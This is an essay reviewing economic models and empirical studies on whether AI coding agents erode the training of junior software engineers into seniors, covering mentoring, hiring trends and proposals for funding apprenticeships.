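Garicano and Rayo (2025) model this problem in *Training in the Age of AI*. In their model, an apprentice has no money and cannot credibly promise to pay later, so they do menial work for less than it is worth in exchange for knowledge. Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) explains that the expert wants to prolong the training to get as much of this work as possible.

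AI affects the bargain in two ways. It does the simplest work almost for free, so an apprentice is of no use to the expert until they know enough to outperform it. It may also make fully trained people more productive. Garicano and Rayo compare the two effects with what they call the expertise leverage ratio:

ratio = output of a fully trained person ÷ output of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI

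If the ratio is above e (about 2.72), training is at least as profitable as it was before AI. If it is below e, the expert has less knowledge left to sell and the apprenticeship becomes shorter, which gives the firm less time to earn back what it spent on hiring and teaching. Further advances in AI can then make the apprenticeship collapse.

Suppose a novice must produce 40 units of work to outperform today's agents, and a fully trained engineer using agents produces 160. The ratio of 4 is high enough to sustain training. The next agents raise these figures to 80 and 200, so the trained engineer is more productive but the ratio falls to 2.5. In this model, AI increases the incentive to train when it improves experts' work proportionally faster than its own unaided work.

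The result guarantees that training is safe if the ratio is above e, but training does not have to stop if the ratio is lower. The exact threshold also depends on the model's assumptions, and nobody seems to have measured the ratio for software engineers. To measure it, a firm would have to know what its best engineers produce with agents and what the agents could produce alone, and productivity trials have not settled even the first.

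### Learning from weaker mentors

Garicano and Rayo study one expert and one apprentice. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models a whole economy and finds that automation can damage training even if every junior still has a job.

In this model, people work for two periods, first as novices and then as experts. An expert runs a project made up of routine tasks. Machines do some of these tasks better than novices would, and the expert hires novices for the rest. Each novice works for one expert and ends up exactly as skilled as that expert. Novices cannot borrow or pay for their training, so the most they can offer is to work for nothing. Even then, the best experts have too few places for everyone who wants to learn from them.

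Only the better experts find it profitable to run projects, and each of them trains more than one novice. Each generation is therefore more skilled than the last, and in the long run output grows from one generation to the next by the factor

1 + g = n^θ

where n is the number of novices per expert and θ is larger when the best experts are further ahead of the rest.

Ide illustrates the model with n = 1.7 and θ = 0.5, which makes output grow by about 30% per generation (√1.7 ≈ 1.30). When machines then take over more of the tasks, each expert needs only 1.2 novices instead of 1.7, and output immediately rises by 68%. Machines do the newly automated tasks better, which multiplies output by 1.41. Less skilled experts can also hire the novices that the best experts no longer need, which multiplies it by another 1.19.

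But growth falls to about 10% per generation (√1.2 ≈ 1.10). Output falls by 16% each generation relative to an economy that had not automated these tasks, so the whole gain is gone after three generations (1.68 × 0.84³ ≈ 1). These numbers are illustrations, not forecasts.

Growth slows because novices move to weaker mentors. Suppose the best payments team in a city takes on two juniors instead of four, and the other two find jobs at a company where nobody has seen a lock bring down a busy service. The number of junior jobs is the same, but those two learn less and will later have less to teach.

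The best experts ignore this loss because novices cannot pay them to prevent it, so the experts may automate more than is good for society. In Ide's model, automation makes society worse off overall if people give enough weight to future income.

Ide acknowledges that there is little systematic evidence that AI is moving juniors to weaker mentors, beyond press reports that some graduates are joining smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them. There is stronger evidence that mentors matter. In a study Ide cites, Emanuel and colleagues used office closures and later return-to-office rules at a Fortune 500 company to examine the effect of working near experienced colleagues. Younger engineers who worked near them received more feedback and later wrote better code. They were also more likely to leave for better jobs, which is what a firm would fear under Becker's argument.

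AI can also increase training in this model. It can create new tasks that only people can do, so the best experts hire more novices, or it can reduce supervision enough that experts take on more projects. Suppose a senior runs two projects with three juniors on each. If agents cut this to two juniors per project but let the senior run four projects, the senior trains eight people instead of six. If the senior still has time for only two projects, the senior trains four.

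Coding agents seem unlikely at present to expand what experts can supervise, since Chen and Stratton found that code review takes longer after firms adopt agents. Ide also thinks the evidence so far fits a loss of junior work better than an expansion of what experts can supervise.

In the basic model, novices absorb all of their mentor's skill by working alongside them, whichever tasks they do and however they do them. The experiments on learning suggest that a junior who works for an excellent engineer but leaves the thinking to an agent may absorb much less. But juniors also learn from their own failures, from books and perhaps from agents, so a weaker mentor may do less harm than the model implies.

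### Why a hiring freeze might end by itself

In *Pyramids, Diamonds, and Oscillations*, Friebel, Huang and colleagues (2026) give a reason to think firms would eventually correct a shortage of seniors. In their model, firms have a fixed amount of work, and juniors learn by doing some of it. When AI raises productivity, firms at first stop hiring juniors, but start again as seniors leave.

Suppose a firm has 100 units of work a year. Seniors do two units each and juniors one, so 40 seniors and 20 juniors can do it all. Four seniors leave each year, and four juniors become seniors. AI then makes everyone 25% more productive. The 40 seniors can now do all the work alone, so the firm employs no juniors. A year later, only 36 seniors remain. They can do 90 units, so the firm needs eight juniors for the other ten. The number of juniors continues to rise until the firm has 32 seniors and 16 juniors,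 the same ratio as before.

After a large enough shock, firms can swing back and forth between too few juniors and too many. Friebel and colleagues call the people who would have started their careers during a hiring freeze a "lost cohort". Those who start a few years later benefit from the shortage of seniors. If AI mainly helps juniors learn faster, however, firms will permanently need fewer of them, because each junior position will produce more seniors.

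Friebel and colleagues quote Matt Garman, the head of Amazon Web Services, who called replacing juniors with AI "the dumbest thing I've ever heard" because in ten years nobody would have learned anything. This suggests that some firms understand the problem, but a firm can understand it and still leave the training of juniors to others.

The model may be too optimistic for architecture. In it, juniors learn as much from a task with AI as they would without it, and firms can respond to a shortage of seniors by hiring juniors, some of whom are ready by the next period. If architectural judgement takes ten years to form, firms that hire juniors only once there is a shortage will wait about ten years for new seniors. But the model may be too pessimistic about hiring, because the amount of work is fixed. If cheaper software led customers to want 25% more of it, the firm in the example would have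 no reason to stop employing juniors.

### Junior hiring so far

Employment figures fit the first stage of such a freeze. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses American payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. From November 2022 to June 2026, the number of employees aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the others. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. The difference came mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, rather than from more of them losing or leaving their jobs.

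Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, compared firms instead of occupations. They identified 10,433 American firms that had advertised for people to build generative AI into their work. Junior employment at these firms fell relative to other firms from the beginning of 2023 and was about 9% lower after six quarters, again mostly because of slower hiring. The trend in senior employment did not change.

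There are at least two rival explanations. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022 and 2023, which discouraged firms from expanding, and technology companies were cutting back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap between the fifths of occupations most and least exposed to AI, also about 19%, was still 17% after they accounted for exposure to interest rates. A similar gap remained when they excluded technology firms or computer occupations. Hosseini and Lichtinger found no sign that juniors at the firms adopting AI were more sensitive to interest rate changes.

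Education is harder to rule out as an explanation for the gap, which shrank to about 6% and was no longer statistically significant when Brynjolfsson and colleagues accounted for the share of graduates in each occupation. Graduates may have had a bad few years for reasons unrelated to AI, or AI may be replacing the kind of knowledge that universities teach. The researchers cannot separate these explanations, and they do not present the gap as an estimate of AI's effect.

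It is still uncertain how much of the decline among young software developers was due to the post-pandemic correction. The gap that remains when computer occupations are excluded shows only that the correction cannot explain what happened to young people in other jobs.

Junior employment at the firms Hosseini and Lichtinger studied began to fall only months after ChatGPT came out, two years before coding agents became common. They suggest that firms may have cut hiring because of what they expected AI to do. Some of the jobs may come back if those expectations were too high, but hiring could stay low if agents have since met them.

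*Will AI Replace Juniors?* (Rost and Stephany, 2026) cites a study by Westby and colleagues in which junior software vacancies fell relative to senior ones after ChatGPT arrived. Employers asked for more experience, problem solving and communication in the junior vacancies that remained.

Rost and Stephany also ran an experiment with managers at 1,435 German firms, about 15% of them in information and communications technology. The managers imagined that they needed more staff in the long term, either for standardised tasks or for complex tasks that required judgement and knowledge of the context. Those with the complex tasks were 0.54 points less willing, on a five-point scale, to use AI instead of hiring a junior. The choice was hypothetical, but it suggests that firms will still hire juniors who can do complex work. Such juniors, however, need some judgement before they arrive, and firms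 used to help them acquire it.

### Mentors and their time

Russinovich and Hanselman, both Microsoft executives, propose that mentors take on three to five beginners each. They call this "preceptorship", a term also used in medical training, and want firms to treat training beginners as a goal in itself. Emanuel and colleagues' results suggest that close contact with experienced engineers helps, but there seem to be no published results on preceptorship itself.

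It would also make training more expensive. If a mentor whose work is worth 240 a year spent half of one year on four beginners, that would add 30 to the cost of training each one. In the example with agents, the total would rise from 140 to 170, and the firm would need five years and eight months to recover it. A firm that already finds juniors too expensive would need another reason to agree, such as evidence that mentoring shortens the training or produces better engineers.

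Employers do not bear this cost in Google Summer of Code, but mentors' time is still scarce. Since 2005, the programme has paired newcomers, who receive stipends, with volunteer mentors in more than 1,000 open-source organisations. Xing and colleagues studied 15 discussions on the mentors' private mailing list and interviewed 15 mentors and administrators in the summer of 2026.

Mentors used to choose newcomers by their project proposals and by how they handled small starter tasks. AI can now write the proposals and complete the tasks. One mentor accepted an applicant with a convincing proposal, then discovered that the applicant could not use Git, the standard tool for tracking versions of code. Another had a contributor who could not submit more pull requests until their AI allowance renewed.

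Mentors therefore spend more time checking and less time teaching. One mentor estimated that reviews take 20% to 30% longer when a contributor discloses using AI, because the code then goes through extra tests. One organisation left the programme because it could not keep up with the additional work. This is also a problem for the future, since some newcomers later return as mentors.

An organisation's rules on AI-written code affect how much checking its mentors must do. If it restricts such code, mentors have to work out who or what wrote each contribution, which they have found close to impossible. If it requires contributors to understand their code, mentors can ask them to explain it, and contributors also learn something from the conversation. Some organisations now ask applicants to write code while a mentor watches, or design starter tasks that require knowledge of the project.

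AI also saves mentors some time. One mentor used it to prepare introductory material and answer newcomers' questions quickly, and others had it give contributors feedback before a person looked at their code. Xing and colleagues did not interview any newcomers or test what they had learned, but their study suggests that a firm introducing preceptorship should expect its mentors to spend part of their time finding out what beginners really understand.

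### Tools meant to support learning

*Vibe-GUIDE* (Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a map of the program helps developers follow what an agent is doing. The map appears next to the chat window and updates as the agent changes the code. It has a card for each part of the program, labelled with what that part does, and arrows showing how the parts work together.

The experiment had 16 participants with two to ten years of programming experience. Half of them, chosen at random, had the map. All 16 used the same agent and completed three tasks, each building on the one before. They then answered questions about the features they had built, and could look at the code as they answered.

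The median score was 6 out of 16 with the map and 5.5 without it. The group was too small to rule out a large effect in either direction. Developers with the map did better on questions about how parts of the program were related (a median of 7.5 out of 18, compared with 4), but worse on questions about where to find particular code. Either difference could be due to chance.

The groups differed more clearly in pace. Developers without the map took about four and a half minutes longer on the later tasks than on the first, while those with it took about the same time throughout. Chou and colleagues think the map helped people carry their understanding from one task to the next. If developers with a map really do understand relationships better, that would matter for architecture, because architects have to keep those relationships in mind. But an AI model marked all the answers, and the experiment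 measured understanding of one program on one day, not whether anyone became a better engineer.

The median developer earned little more than a third of the marks, even though both groups had just spent 45 minutes on these features and had the code in front of them.

AI tutors with guardrails have been better tested for their effect on learning. In Bastani and colleagues' mathematics trial, limiting the assistant to hints seems to have prevented the harm to exam scores but did not detectably raise them. Some of Shen and Tamkin's participants protected their own learning by asking for explanations, but guardrails also protect people who would not think to ask.

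The students with hints also did far better during practice than those without AI. If junior engineers could likewise produce more without learning less, the net training cost of 140 would fall. But school mathematics has known answers, so a tutor can tell when a student is on the wrong track. A tutor that helped a junior divide up a payment system would often have to judge the design without a known answer to check it against.

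Another possibility is to give the AI to the mentor. The Slow Panic's *the apprenticeship cliff* describes a randomised experiment with Tutor CoPilot, which suggests to human tutors what they might ask or check next. Students whose tutors had this help were more likely to master the topic, with the largest gains for lower-rated tutors. The tutors also gave away the answer less often. If a similar tool worked in software, more engineers could become good mentors, which would ease the scarcity central to Ide's model. But tutoring is a much narrower job than training an architect, and nobody has shown that the result carries over.

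### Work without AI

Firms could also have juniors do some of their work without AI. *The Capability Transfer* (2026), a theoretical paper, models a senior as someone who is competent at tasks where people cannot trust AI's output. In this model, juniors reach that level only by practising such tasks unaided, because practice at tasks that AI does well gives them a fluency that the tool already supplies. The paper therefore recommends that firms assign juniors a share of the difficult work and accept lower quality for a time, which it calls "frontier apprenticeship".

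On this view, a junior on the payment system would gain little from hand-coding the page that lists a shop's last 20 payments. They would gain more from designing refunds without an agent, with a senior ready to catch the lock before the code is released. Lave's tailors learned in almost the reverse order, starting with hems and buttons and cutting the cloth last. A junior who has never done the simple tasks may not be able to learn from the difficult ones. The model also implies that juniors will run out of suitable work as agents improve, because there will be fewer tasks that agents cannot do.

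The paper proposes a theory but reports no trial of it. The broader case for working without AI relies on learning experiments in which people practised for an hour or two, and on comparisons with pilots who keep up their manual flying. Having juniors work without AI would also cost firms money in the short run, because juniors add even less to the team's output without an agent.

### Ways to pay for it

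Better teaching does not by itself give a firm a reason to pay for it. Kellogg Insight lists several ways to change that. Trainees could agree to work for lower pay for some time after training. In the example with agents, even a promise to stay for five years on ordinary pay would be enough, since the firm would earn 150 after spending 140. Governments could also subsidise training through grants or loans.

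Rayo would rather improve education, so that graduates already know enough to be worth more than AI when they start work. Rayo recommends teaching principles that apply to many kinds of work, because they help people direct AI and judge its output. But current models are also strongest on these general principles, as their scores of over 90% on textbook questions about architecture show. Universities may do more for future architects by having them run a system with real users and changing requirements for a year than by adding another lecture course. None of these proposals includes data on how people trained this way later perform.

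### The reply that nobody ever planned the training

One answer to the fifth premise is that the software industry never had a deliberate system for training senior engineers, so agents cannot have destroyed it. Firms hired juniors to fix bugs, and some of those juniors became good designers. Others learned before anyone employed them, like the South Korean founder who wrote code to order as a student. If Ericsson was right, junior jobs were not a good way to train people, since ordinary work rarely includes the practice and feedback that build skill.

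This is too sweeping, because Google Summer of Code is more than twenty years old and some large companies have formal programmes for beginners. It is probably a fair description of how most engineers learned, though. The industry produced senior engineers without a plan, and it may do so again in a way nobody has foreseen. For example, beginners can now use agents to build and run small products of their own, where they would have real customers and have to deal with their own failures. They would train in their own time, so no employer would risk losing its investment. But few of these products would have enough traffic for a locked balance to matter, and hardly any would grow into something like Segment's 140 services.

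The lack of a plan also makes this loss of training easier to miss than the closure of a formal programme. A firm that gives its small bugs to agents sees them fixed faster, and may not notice that its junior engineers have learned less until it needs to promote one.
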